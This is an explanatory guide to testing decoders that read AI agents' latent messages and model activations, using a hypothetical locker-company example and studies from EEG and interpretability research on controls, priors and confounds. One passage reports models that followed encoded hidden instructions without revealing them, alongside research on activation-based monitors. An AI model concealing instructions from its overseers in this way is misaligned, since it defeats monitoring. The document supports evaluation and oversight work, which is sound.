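A clean split costs data. If a test participant also heard a training story, that recording can't go into either set, and Yin and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The same thing happens with messages. Suppose a company has five dispatchers, each built on a different model, and eight messages from each of them for each of ten templates, 400 in all. To test on a new dispatcher and new templates together, it holds out one dispatcher and two templates:

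| | Eight training templates | Two held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| Four training dispatchers | 256 messages for training | 64 left over |
| One held-out dispatcher | 64 left over | 16 messages for testing |

The 128 left-over messages can't count towards the combined claim, but they can test each change separately. One group of 64 tests the decoder on new templates from familiar dispatchers, and the other tests it on familiar templates from a new dispatcher. If accuracy falls, the company can see which change caused it.

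### Split by what the claim is about

The developer should hold out whole units of whatever the decoder is supposed to generalise to.

| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| The decoder works on new conversations of a familiar kind | Whole conversations |
| It works when the records have a new wording or layout | Whole templates |
| It works when the agents do a different job, such as handling returns | Whole tasks |
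| It works on messages from a different or updated model | Whole senders |

The locker company wants to trust the decoder's readings when the agents do something nobody planned, and holding out single messages is much too easy a test of that. It asks the vendor to repeat the cross-validation with two whole templates in each fold. Accuracy falls from 82% to 70%, with 280 of the 400 messages read correctly.

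The decoder is still far better than guessing, so it has learned more than the wording of particular records. The 82% would be a reasonable forecast for a company that never changed its templates. For this company 70% is the better figure, though it is probably still optimistic because every held-out template was about a parcel in a locker. A clean split also can't rule out that the decoder relies on cues that accompany the locker number in every template, since those cues appear in both the training and test data.

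The choice of split affects some decoders more than others. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) compared splits on EEG recordings of 74 people doing memory tasks. Accuracy differed by up to 12.7% for one type of classifier and up to 30.4% for another, depending on whether the split kept each block of the experiment together. A careless split can therefore rank the wrong decoder first. Readers often can't check for this problem, because many studies don't describe their split. In one review that the paper cites, 93% of studies named their cross-validation method but only 25% explained how they had split the data.

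Holding out whole blocks can also underestimate a decoder's accuracy. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, found that random splits overestimated accuracy and block-wise splits tended to underestimate it, by amounts that varied with the features the classifier used. A decoder trained on only a few blocks may learn patterns specific to those blocks and fail on a new one, even though it would have succeeded with more varied training data. An underestimate is the safer error for a tool that people will rely on in audits, and adding more templates to the training set should reduce the underestimate.

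A held-out set also becomes less useful with reuse. If the vendor sees the 70%, adjusts the decoder and tests it on the same templates again, those templates have become part of development. The company should keep a few templates that the vendor never sees and use them for the final test.

### Count conversations as well as messages

Even with a clean split, a small test can't distinguish a weak decoder from lucky guessing. A decoder that guesses among four lockers will average 5 correct out of 20, but it will get 8 or more right about 10% of the time and 9 or more about 4% of the time. A decoder therefore needs 9 correct out of 20 (45%) to pass a test at the 5% level. With 400 messages, it needs only 115 correct (about 29%).

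These thresholds assume that each message is a separate piece of evidence. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

Suppose the 400 messages come from 20 conversations of 20 messages each. If the decoder does well in some conversations and badly in others, messages from the same conversation partly repeat each other's evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if two results from the same conversation are no more alike than two from different ones, and 1 if the decoder always gets a whole conversation right or a whole conversation wrong. With n messages in conversations of m messages each, the effective sample size is

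n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 38. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 70% then runs from about 55% to 85%, instead of the 65.5% to 74.5% expected from 400 independent examples.

Clustering doesn't always change the threshold for beating chance. If software draws a new random locker for every message, a decoder with no information will be right or wrong independently each time, so the threshold stays at 29%. In ordinary logs, all the parcels in a conversation may be in the same locker, so one lucky guess can count as 20 correct answers. With an effective sample of 38, the decoder would need about 15 correct, or 39%.

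A permutation test avoids having to estimate ρ. The tester leaves the decoder's readings as they are, reassigns the lists of true lockers at random among the conversations, and recalculates the accuracy. Each list moves as a whole, so the resemblance between messages in the same conversation stays intact. After B such shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is

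p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

With four conversations of five messages each, it is possible to check every arrangement by hand.

| Conversation | True locker, all five messages | Decoder's reading, all five messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

The decoder is right 10 times out of 20. Of the 24 ways to assign the four lists to the four conversations, 7 give 10 or more correct answers, so the p-value is 7/24, or 29%. If the messages were independent, the probability of guessing at least 10 correctly would be 1.4%. With four conversations, only a perfect score could pass at the 5% level (1/24, or 4.2%). With 20 conversations, there are too many arrangements to list, so the tester would draw perhaps 10,000 at random.

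Shuffling the answers after training tests whether the readings match the true lockers better than chance, but a leaky decoder can easily pass. To detect leakage, the tester reassigns the lists before training and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and the normalisation. Accuracy should then average about 25%. If it is much higher, information is leaking. White and Power used a version of this check in which they gave random labels to half the blocks in their data, and accuracy under random splits did not fall. The check can expose choices made on the test set. It can also expose a decoder that recognises conversations, if the locker stays the same throughout each conversation. It can miss near-duplicates, because the shuffle may give two copies of a message different labels.

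If the results are too uncertain, the company should collect more conversations rather than longer ones. Ten times as many messages from the same 20 conversations would raise the effective sample size only from 38 to 40, while 400 messages spread over 100 conversations would raise it to 160. Likewise, the uncertainty of a claim about new templates depends on the number of templates, and the vendor has only ten.

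## Check that the words come from the message

With whole templates held out, the vendor's decoder named the right locker for 70% of the messages. But besides the 16 vectors, the vendor gives the decoder a prompt containing the courier's question to the dispatcher, so that the readings make sense as replies. Some of those questions name a locker, such as "The customer thinks it's in locker 3, is that right?" The decoder could name the right locker in such cases without using the message.

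The decoder prior is what a decoder would output from its own knowledge and prompt without a message. Any decoder that writes fluent English has a strong prior, because fluency depends on predicting which words are likely. Testers can't remove the prior, but they can measure how much of the score comes from it.

### Four controls

Each control takes away the true message and leaves the prompt and the scoring unchanged. The figures are illustrative.

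| Input besides the prompt | Right lockers out of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The true message | 280 | 70% |
| No message | 132 | 33% |
| Noise with the same mean and spread | 108 | 27% |
| An other-example message | 160 | 40% |
| Nothing, with an ordinary language model in place of the decoder | 160 | 40% |

Omitting the message or replacing it with noise has the same drawback here as in tests of the receiver, because the decoder was not trained on such input. Without a message, it may answer that there is no parcel even when the courier's question names the locker, and with noise it may produce gibberish. Both controls can therefore make the true message look more informative than it is.

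An other-example message avoids this problem, but it should come from a different conversation, because neighbouring messages may be about the same locker.

The last row uses a text-only model, a capable language model that gets the decoder's prompt and makes its best guess. A missing message can't disrupt it, because it doesn't take one as input. Its score shows how much can be guessed from the prompt alone.

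### The shuffled floor and the gain over it

The shuffled floor is the decoder's score when it is given messages from other examples. Here it is 40%, above the 25% expected from guessing among four lockers, because the courier's question names the right locker in 80 of the 400 cases and the decoder copies it. In the other 320 cases, the decoder is right by chance a quarter of the time, which adds another 80 correct answers.

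The gain over the floor is the share of the remaining distance that the decoder covers when it gets the true message:

gain = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor) = (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 50%

Suppose the decoder reads the answer from the message in a fraction g of cases and guesses from its prior in the rest, where it is right with probability f. Its score is then s = g + (1 − g) · f, and solving for g gives the formula. If the vendor drops the courier's question from the prompt, the decoder should get about 62.5% right with true messages (200 out of 320) and 25% with shuffled ones, which is a lower score than before but still a gain of 50%.

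The gain also shows when a decoder is guessing other parts of the reading. A decoder that always prints "fragile" scores the same with true and shuffled messages, so its gain is zero.

The shuffled floor can be too low if the decoder uses the courier's question only when the message is unclear. A message from another example is clear but wrong, so the decoder follows it and ignores the question, and the floor drops towards 25%. The question can still help with the true messages, so part of the gain over this floor may come from the question. The text-only model avoids this problem because it scores 40% whatever the decoder does. The tester should calculate the gain over each control and rely on the smaller figure.

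A gain is also unstable when the floor is high. If the floor is 95%, a score of 96% is a gain of 20%, because it closes one of the five remaining percentage points, but on 400 messages that is a difference of four answers.

### Decoders that work as well on noise as on brain signals

Research on turning EEG recordings into text has shown that a language model's prior can hide how little the output depends on the recording. In the usual design, a network converts the EEG recorded for each word a person reads into vectors, and a pretrained language model turns the vectors into a sentence. In normal use, the language model builds on the words it has already written, but some evaluations instead supplied the correct previous words at every step, a training technique called teacher forcing. A language model given "It's not a particularly good" needs little information from the EEG to predict the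 next word.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained such decoders on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. The recordings came from ZuCo, a dataset of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and the test sentences did not occur in training. These are the BLEU-1 scores for a decoder built on the language model BART:

| Trained on | Tested on | With the correct previous words | With its own previous words |
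|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The decoder that only ever received noise did slightly better than the one that received EEG. For one film review, the two versions produced the same broken sentence when they were given the correct previous words. Without those words, both wrote in the style they had learned from Wikipedia biographies. The version with EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the version with noise wrote about someone's university education.

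It is worth training a second decoder on noise, because it shows how well a decoder can do from the training sentences alone. It also helps in judging small differences. When it wasn't given the correct previous words, a decoder built on another language model, T5, scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise. The version trained on noise also scored 0.4 points higher on EEG than on noise, though it had had no chance to learn anything about EEG, so at least some of the first decoder's 1.2-point difference could be chance rather than real decoding.

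*Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) likewise reports that many of these models do as well on noise as on EEG, or better.

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the recordings were at fault, because a person's EEG for the same sentence changes from day to day and ZuCo has no repeated readings from which a decoder could learn what stays constant. The researchers built a dataset called COFETT, in which participants read a sentence and then recalled it silently, word by word. Over eight days, each participant repeated 1,124 sentences four times and another 252 sentences 16 times. The researchers trained the decoder to predict a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the sentence's meaning, instead of text. They scored it by the correlation between its prediction and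 the true embedding, without supplying any correct words.

For the BART-based decoder, this correlation was 0.149 with EEG and 0.060 with noise. All eight systems in the comparison showed a similar gap. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repetitions from the training data, the gap almost vanished, and both correlations rounded to 0.060.

This is some evidence that EEG carries information about a silently recalled sentence, which is a much weaker claim than that EEG can be turned into text. When the same systems wrote sentences, their BLEU-1 scores on COFETT were at most 0.21 points above the scores for noise. The researchers also split the training and test data by session, but every session in the second half of the experiment used the same 252 sentences, so those test sentences were also in the training data. A decoder could do well by recognising a familiar sentence.

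For all eight systems, the correlations with noise on COFETT match those on ZuCo to the last digit, although the two datasets contain different sentences, so the noise test may not have been run separately on COFETT.

Even a new noise test would be inconclusive, because noise doesn't look like EEG. A better control would use recordings of the same person recalling a different sentence. *Brain-to-text*, an early study that decoded speech from electrodes on the surface of the brain, used a similar control. It shifted the training recordings by half their length while leaving the labels in place, then trained and tested as usual. The shifted data still had the typical properties of brain activity, and each phrase was as common as before, so the score measured what the dictionary and language model could do without neural information.

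### Realistic pictures from shuffled scans

Image decoders have a prior too, and it can be harder to notice because the results look like photographs. A translator, often a linear regression, first turns a brain scan into features of the picture the person is looking at, and a generator then turns those features into an image. If the generator is a modern text-to-image model, it produces a realistic picture from almost any features.

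*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such decoders, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain Diffuser. Both had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. The researchers trained and tested them on Deeprecon, a dataset designed so that the categories in the test pictures don't appear in the training pictures. The output still looked realistic but no longer resembled what people had seen. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes. iCNN, an older and simpler method, gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

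The first dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Its pictures fell into about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test pictures came from the same clusters. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a test picture's cluster from the training data, in many cases the translator never identified the right cluster, which is worse than guessing at random among the 40.

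They explain this failure with what they call output dimension collapse. Let y₁ to y_N be the feature vectors of the N training pictures. For any new scan, a linear regression trained on them predicts

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The new scan determines only the weights m, so the prediction is always a mixture of training vectors. Suppose one feature measures how much a picture looks like a plain geometric shape, and its value is zero in every training picture. Then it is zero in every prediction, and the decoder can't report a shape. More examples of the same kinds of picture don't help. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, the translator failed completely on new clusters when it had trained on few clusters, and succeeded when it had trained on many. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

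The formula assumes that every feature is predicted from the same inputs. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2026) shows that a translator trained on little data can handle unseen pictures if each feature depends on only a few of the inputs. The risk of collapse therefore depends on the decoder's design and training set. But a decoder trained only on messages about four lockers is an obvious candidate. It has only lockers to mix, so it may turn a note about the van's tyres into a mixture of lockers.

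The generator adds details that are not in its input. Shirakawa and colleagues skipped the brain data and gave each generator the true features of a picture, which is what a perfect translator would have produced. The two modern decoders still produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance, so some of the detail in their reconstructions must come from the generator, however good the scan is.

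In one test, Shirakawa and colleagues took each point in the scans and shuffled its values across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between a scan and its picture. They generated five images from each shuffled scan and kept the one most similar to the picture the person had seen. Many of the images they kept were convincing. The StableDiffusionReconstruction paper had also selected its images by picking the best of five.

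### Picking the best of several outputs

Choosing among outputs by comparing them with the right answer gives a decoder extra guesses. If each of n independent guesses is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A decoder that guesses among four lockers is right 25% of the time. With five independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The vendor could therefore show the company impressive readings from a decoder that had learned nothing.

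Extra guesses can come from a model's layers as well as from repeated runs. When researchers test Patchscopes, they often patch an activation into each layer of the explaining model in turn and count the case as correct if any output contains the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, that means 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing the answer by luck, the score would be about 28%. Outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the inflation should be smaller, but it can still be large.

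*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares a decoder with a model that cannot see the activations. The researchers trained a model on the tastes of made-up people, with the answers shuffled so that nobody could infer them from a name. When a hit at any layer counted as correct, Patchscopes named the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time. The researchers then asked a text-only model, with no access to activations, the same questions 32 times and again counted any hit. It scored 19% on both.

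The same problem appears with far fewer attempts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a set of altered models, each with its own target word. A reading counts as a hit if any of its four samples contains the word. As a control, the researchers also counted how often each word appeared in the readings for the other models. Most words rarely did, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of these control readings. If the four samples were independent, a 12% chance of "book" in each sample would be enough to produce that rate. A high hit rate for the model whose target word was "book" would therefore be weak evidence that the word came from the message.

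*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing each decoder's best layer on a separate validation set. If a test counts success on any of several attempts, the shuffled floor must use the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.

Drawing several samples can also help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares ways to judge how far to trust an oracle's answer about a secret word. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed, and it needed only five labelled words for tuning. An auditor can measure agreement without knowing the right answer. But a decoder that gives the same answer for every message would also show perfect agreement, so the tester has to check that agreement drops, or at least that the answer changes, when the decoder gets messages from other examples.

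### Answers that need only the text

Even if the decoder scores low with shuffled activations, it may have added information that the original activation didn't contain. For example, it may answer "Paris" when the activation encodes only "France". Given an activation about Japan from another example, it will answer "Tokyo", so its score drops sharply under shuffling. This shows that the decoder used the activation, but not that the activation contained the capital.

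Li and colleagues studied this problem using questions about the currency of a country, the maker of a product and four similar relations. They tested Patchscopes, which gets one activation, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles that trains the explaining model and gives it the activations of every token. The control was an untrained copy of the same model that got the original text and the question. These are average accuracies over the six kinds of question:

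| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only model | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only model did as well as LIT on Llama and better on Ministral, even though the scoring put it at a disadvantage by checking only the first 20 tokens of an answer, which penalises wordy models. On Llama, LIT was significantly better on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on the origin of foods. But the test as a whole gives no reason to think that LIT had access to anything beyond the text.

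The researchers then tested whether the activations contained enough of the text for a decoder to work this way. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations. Given every token's activations, it reproduced the text almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 95. A text-only model that answered from these rebuilt texts again averaged 0.64.

A single activation was much harder to invert. Given one activation from a text about a club moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005, the best model produced a club moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. A release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003. The model kept the form of the sentence but changed the particulars, which is a dangerous error when the reader needs a specific detail, such as which locker to open.

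Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. Whether a decoder's user needs privileged information depends on what else the user has. A researcher who studies one model usually has the text the model processed, so a decoder that only recovers that text adds nothing. The locker company wants readings for cases where the dispatcher's record is missing, so its text-only model should get the courier's question but not the record. A decoder that only recovered the record would still be valuable to the company. If the company wants to know what the dispatcher concluded from the record, the text-only model should get the record too.

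### When the decoder and the model know different things

Li and colleagues tested whether a reading reflects the target model's knowledge or the explaining model's. They wrote biographies of 72 made-up people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target model on them. The text that produced the activations was just "My name is" followed by the person's name, so the attributes had to come from what the target model had learned.

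The data came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, the attributes were shuffled, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the third, the names and attributes were both invented, as with Gravos Brixuna from Veloria.

On Llama, LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. It failed in the third even though the target model recalled between 50% and 92% of each kind of attribute when the researchers questioned it directly. The clearest evidence comes from the second version, where the same readings matched the original, unshuffled countries 94% of the time. The target model had learned that Aziz was French, but the decoder apparently recovered his name and predicted Pakistan from it.

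Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the explaining model on invented people and using it to read the activations of a model that had never encountered them. A faithful decoder would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, so it was reporting facts that the target model didn't have.

When both models had trained on the invented world, LIT scored 15% to 33% on people who were new to the explaining model. These scores are hard to interpret because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a decoder that had learned them would often guess right. A linear probe did no better overall (18% to 38%), so these activations may not have contained the attributes very clearly.

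A decoder can also take its answer from the question it is given. In one test, the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin, and the question falsely stated that the official currency must be the shekel. LIT's output was "indeed the Shekel". When the question suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT's output corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. The locker company can adapt this test by putting a wrong locker in the courier's question. If the decoder repeats that locker when the message contains a different one, its answer is coming from the question.

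Using a decoder from a different model family might avoid the problem of shared knowledge, but it can be much less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, average accuracy on the six kinds of question fell from 0.64 to about 0.08. The decoder still answered fluently, but it gave Japan as the country of origin for a text about paella. Li and colleagues say better training might fix this, so the result doesn't rule out reading across families. It does mean that a company whose dispatcher and decoder come from different families can't rely on tests in which both were the same model.

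### Secrets that exist only in the weights

The strongest evidence that decoders do more than restore the text comes from facts that were trained into a model but are absent from its conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formal account of monitoring in which only such facts let a monitor with access to activations outperform one that reads the full transcript.

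The secret-word test is of this kind. The oracle trained by Karvonen and colleagues scored 21% on it, which general knowledge can't easily explain. The test used 20 different words, so an oracle that always gave the same word would have scored at most 5%. In another test, models received encoded hidden instructions and followed them without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

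Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 100 made-up people whose attributes were shuffled. They trained each oracle on the original model and applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies, so the oracle itself had never been trained on those facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explaining model to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

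In this dataset, often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute, so repeating one common answer would score around 5%. Against that baseline, 14% is a gain of about 9 percentage points. The oracles were therefore reading information they could not have gotten from any text, but only in a small share of cases.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. The oracles had far more varied training than LIT, and broader training improved scores on open models in Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test. A decoder can extract what another model has learned and still answer mostly from its own knowledge when the two conflict. Its score on facts both models have learned can't show whether its answers come from the other model or from its own knowledge.

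The oracles also guessed when they had no evidence for an answer. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong answers and note that the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty. At 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers about a person are wrong, and they are worded as confidently as the right ones.

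## Rule out cues that travel with the content

The vendor's decoder names the right locker 70% of the time with the true messages and 40% of the time with other-example messages, so it is clearly using something in the vectors. That something may not be the locker number. The company usually puts fragile parcels in lockers 1 and 2, and the vendor took its 400 test messages from ordinary records. These are the numbers of messages (illustrative, like all figures for the company):

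| | Locker 1 | Locker 2 | Locker 3 | Locker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile parcels | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Other parcels | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A decoder that could tell only whether a parcel was fragile could answer "locker 1" for fragile parcels and "locker 4" for the rest. It would be right 200 times out of 400, twice as often as by guessing. Fragility is a confound here because it varies with the locker and the message contains it, but it isn't what the vendor claims the 70% measures.

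The earlier controls can't detect this. Swapping in a message from another example changes the parcel's fragility along with its locker, so the score drops whichever of the two the decoder was using. Holding out templates doesn't help either, because the cue is the same in every template.

To find out how much of the score depends on such cues, the company has to list the likely ones and try to predict the locker from them alone. It then has to build pairs of messages that differ only in the locker and retest the decoder on those pairs.

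### Cues to expect in latent messages

| Confound | How it could lead a decoder to the right locker |
|---|---|
| Task type | Returns always go to locker 4 |
| Agent role | One dispatcher handles only lockers 1 and 2 |
| Topic | Medicines go to the refrigerated locker |
| Length | Records for one locker include an access code, so their messages contain more vectors |
| Position | The dispatcher works through the lockers in order, so a message's place in the conversation predicts its locker |
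| Vector norm, the overall size of a vector | Rarely used lockers produce unusually large vectors |
| Difficulty | Only parcels that are hard to place end up in locker 3 |

Task type and agent role are particularly easy to recover. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, analyses four agents that pass each other hidden states while they solve maths problems, science questions and coding tasks. A linear boundary separated the task types almost perfectly, and the hidden states alone were enough to identify which agent had produced them. Any label that differs between tasks or roles is therefore easy to predict. If a tester labels most of a planner's messages "confident" and most of a critic's "doubtful", a decoder can score well just by telling the two agents apart.

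The same paper looked for information about whether the answer was correct. This signal peaked in the middle layers but was equally strong in a single agent working alone, so the paper attributes it to the underlying model and not to collaboration. A decoder that reads "the solution is right" from a message may therefore be accurate without detecting anything the agents communicated. The four agents' states also contained largely the same information. This overlap is less surprising if the agents all work on the same question, and it may not occur with a dispatcher that has a private record.

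Topic can also be mistaken for content. *HyLaT* plots latent tokens from five datasets along two main directions, which cover 70.5% of the variance, and interprets the clusters as a sign that the tokens "actively encode task-specific semantics". But datasets also differ in format, length and difficulty, and any of these could produce the same clusters.

Yang and colleagues probed LatentMAS on graduate-level science questions and scored the probes from 0 to 100, weighting each class equally. For the first agent, running on Qwen3-8B, probes for the broad field (physics, chemistry or biology) scored 89 on the first hidden state and 62 on 20 latent states together. The subfield score fell from 47 to 23, while a probe given only zeros scored 6. With ordinary text, the subfield score rose from 44 to 62 over 20 states. A decoder that reads many latent steps may therefore identify the field easily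 but have to guess the details.

The locker messages are all the same length, so length can't reveal their content. LatentMAS removes differences in norm by rescaling each hidden state to the norm of an ordinary embedding before feeding it back. Where the number or norm of the vectors varies, a tester can replace each vector with a random one of the same norm, as Yang and colleagues did to study the receiver. If the decoder still beats its floor, those two cues carry some of the answer.

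Difficulty is a harder cue to remove. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that probes could decode a problem's difficulty at every layer of the reasoning models it tested, and that surface features of the problem accounted for about half the variance in the probes' output. A decoder that claims to detect an agent's doubt, or an error in its plan, could instead be detecting that the question is hard.

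### Reaction times, muscles and eyes

Neuroscientists ran into the difficulty problem when studying how the brain stores rules. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) describes brain scans of people applying different rules for responding to stimuli. Classifiers could apparently decode the rule from activity in the prefrontal cortex, although a conventional analysis found no difference. When the researchers controlled for reaction time, the classifiers could no longer decode the rule.

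The two analyses disagreed because they treat individual differences differently. Suppose one person is slower with rule A and another with rule B. A conventional analysis averages the signed differences across people, so they cancel. A classifier trained separately on each person can use slowness in both cases, so its accuracy is above 50% for each person and therefore on average. The company would have the same problem if one dispatcher put fragile parcels in lockers 1 and 2 and another put them in lockers 3 and 4. Fragility would look balanced across the company, but a decoder trained separately on each dispatcher could still use it, so the tester has to balance a confound within each sender.

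Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, repeated the check on their own data and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding. The earlier result therefore doesn't discredit every study of this kind, but researchers have to measure a confound's effect in each dataset because they can't infer it from another.

In recordings of imagined speech, the unwanted signal can come from muscles. In *Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing*, people imagined saying "pa", "ta" or "ka" while electrodes recorded their jaw and lip muscles. One participant's muscles still produced signals during imagined speech, about a tenth as large as during real speech. The lips close for "pa" and not for "ka", so a decoder could identify the syllable from even a faint movement. *Synthesizing intelligible utterances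 from EEG of imagined speech* separates the speaking task from the imagining task to keep muscle activity out of the recordings, which removes the large movements but not necessarily the faint ones.

Eye movements can also travel with the content. In *Brain-Computer Interface Based on Generation of Visual Images*, classifiers could easily distinguish blinks and four directions of eye movement from EEG. If people look in different directions when they imagine different pictures, a decoder could succeed without any information about the picture. A direct test is to decode from the artifacts alone. *Artifacts in EEG-Based BCI Therapies* does this for real movements. It splits each recording into brain and artifact components and classifies each part separately.

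### Predict the answer from the confounds alone

Developers can run the same test on a language model by training a simple classifier on the suspected cues alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran this test on probes said to detect, before a model starts to answer, whether the answer will be correct.

Benchmarks for such probes often combine easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the easy ones right and most of the recent ones wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To break this link, Kazei added 153 questions about obscure older facts, and Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of them wrong. The probe then had to beat four classifiers with no access to hidden states. The simplest used only the words of the question, and the others used features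 such as its length, year, subject and expected difficulty.

| What the probe predicts | Advantage over the best text-only classifier |
|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | +2.4 points |
| Correct or not, older questions only | +3.0 points |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or confident wrong answer | +7.4 points |

The first three differences are no larger than the variation between test folds. Kazei picked the probe's best layer out of 29 but the best of only four text classifiers, so the probe would probably show a small advantage even with no real signal. The fourth result is stronger, and on another model, Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was 16.3 points. The same probing method can therefore read one property from the hidden state and add nothing for another. The results also depend on the model. On two other benchmarks, a correctness probe on Llama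 3.2 3B beat the text classifiers by 21 to 25 points.

### Control tasks

A trained decoder can also score well by memorising which cue goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe does this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. Random tags have no grammar to discover, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

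| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words. Its score of 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar.

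Low selectivity doesn't always mean the probe is flawed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probing method that scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the paper's comparison, but another test indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that vectors contain no information about random tags. A vector that identifies the word also identifies whatever tag someone has assigned to it.

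This weakness becomes useful when the tester suspects a particular cue. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising where the state came from. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts the success rate but nothing else does. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they were reading more than position. The average margin was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores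 1.

For the locker decoder, the vendor could assign a random locker to each combination of template and fragility, then retrain the decoder. A high score would mean the decoder can learn from those cues, but not that the original decoder did.

### Regress the confound out, or match it away

Researchers who find that a confound matters can try to correct for it in data they have already collected. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared the two usual methods, using brain scans of 217 people to predict each person's sex. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone gave a score of about 0.8 out of 1, where guessing gives about 0.5. The researchers wanted to know whether the scans contained any information about sex beyond brain size.

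The first method, matching, discards people until brain size no longer correlates with the label. In one version of the data, this removed 100 of the 217 people. Many scores rose, although losing an important cue and nearly half the people should have lowered them. In a simulation chosen to make the effect easy to see, the classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded cases but only 20% of the remaining ones. Matching had removed the cases that were hard to classify. Matching also narrows the range of the data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which discards much of the data at both ends of the scale.

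The second method, confound regression, corrects each number x in the data by subtracting the part that varies with the confound c:

x_corrected = x − b · c

Here b is the slope of a regression of x on c. When Snoek and colleagues estimated b from all the scans, some scores fell significantly below chance. A classifier with no information should score at chance, so these scores are a sign of bias.

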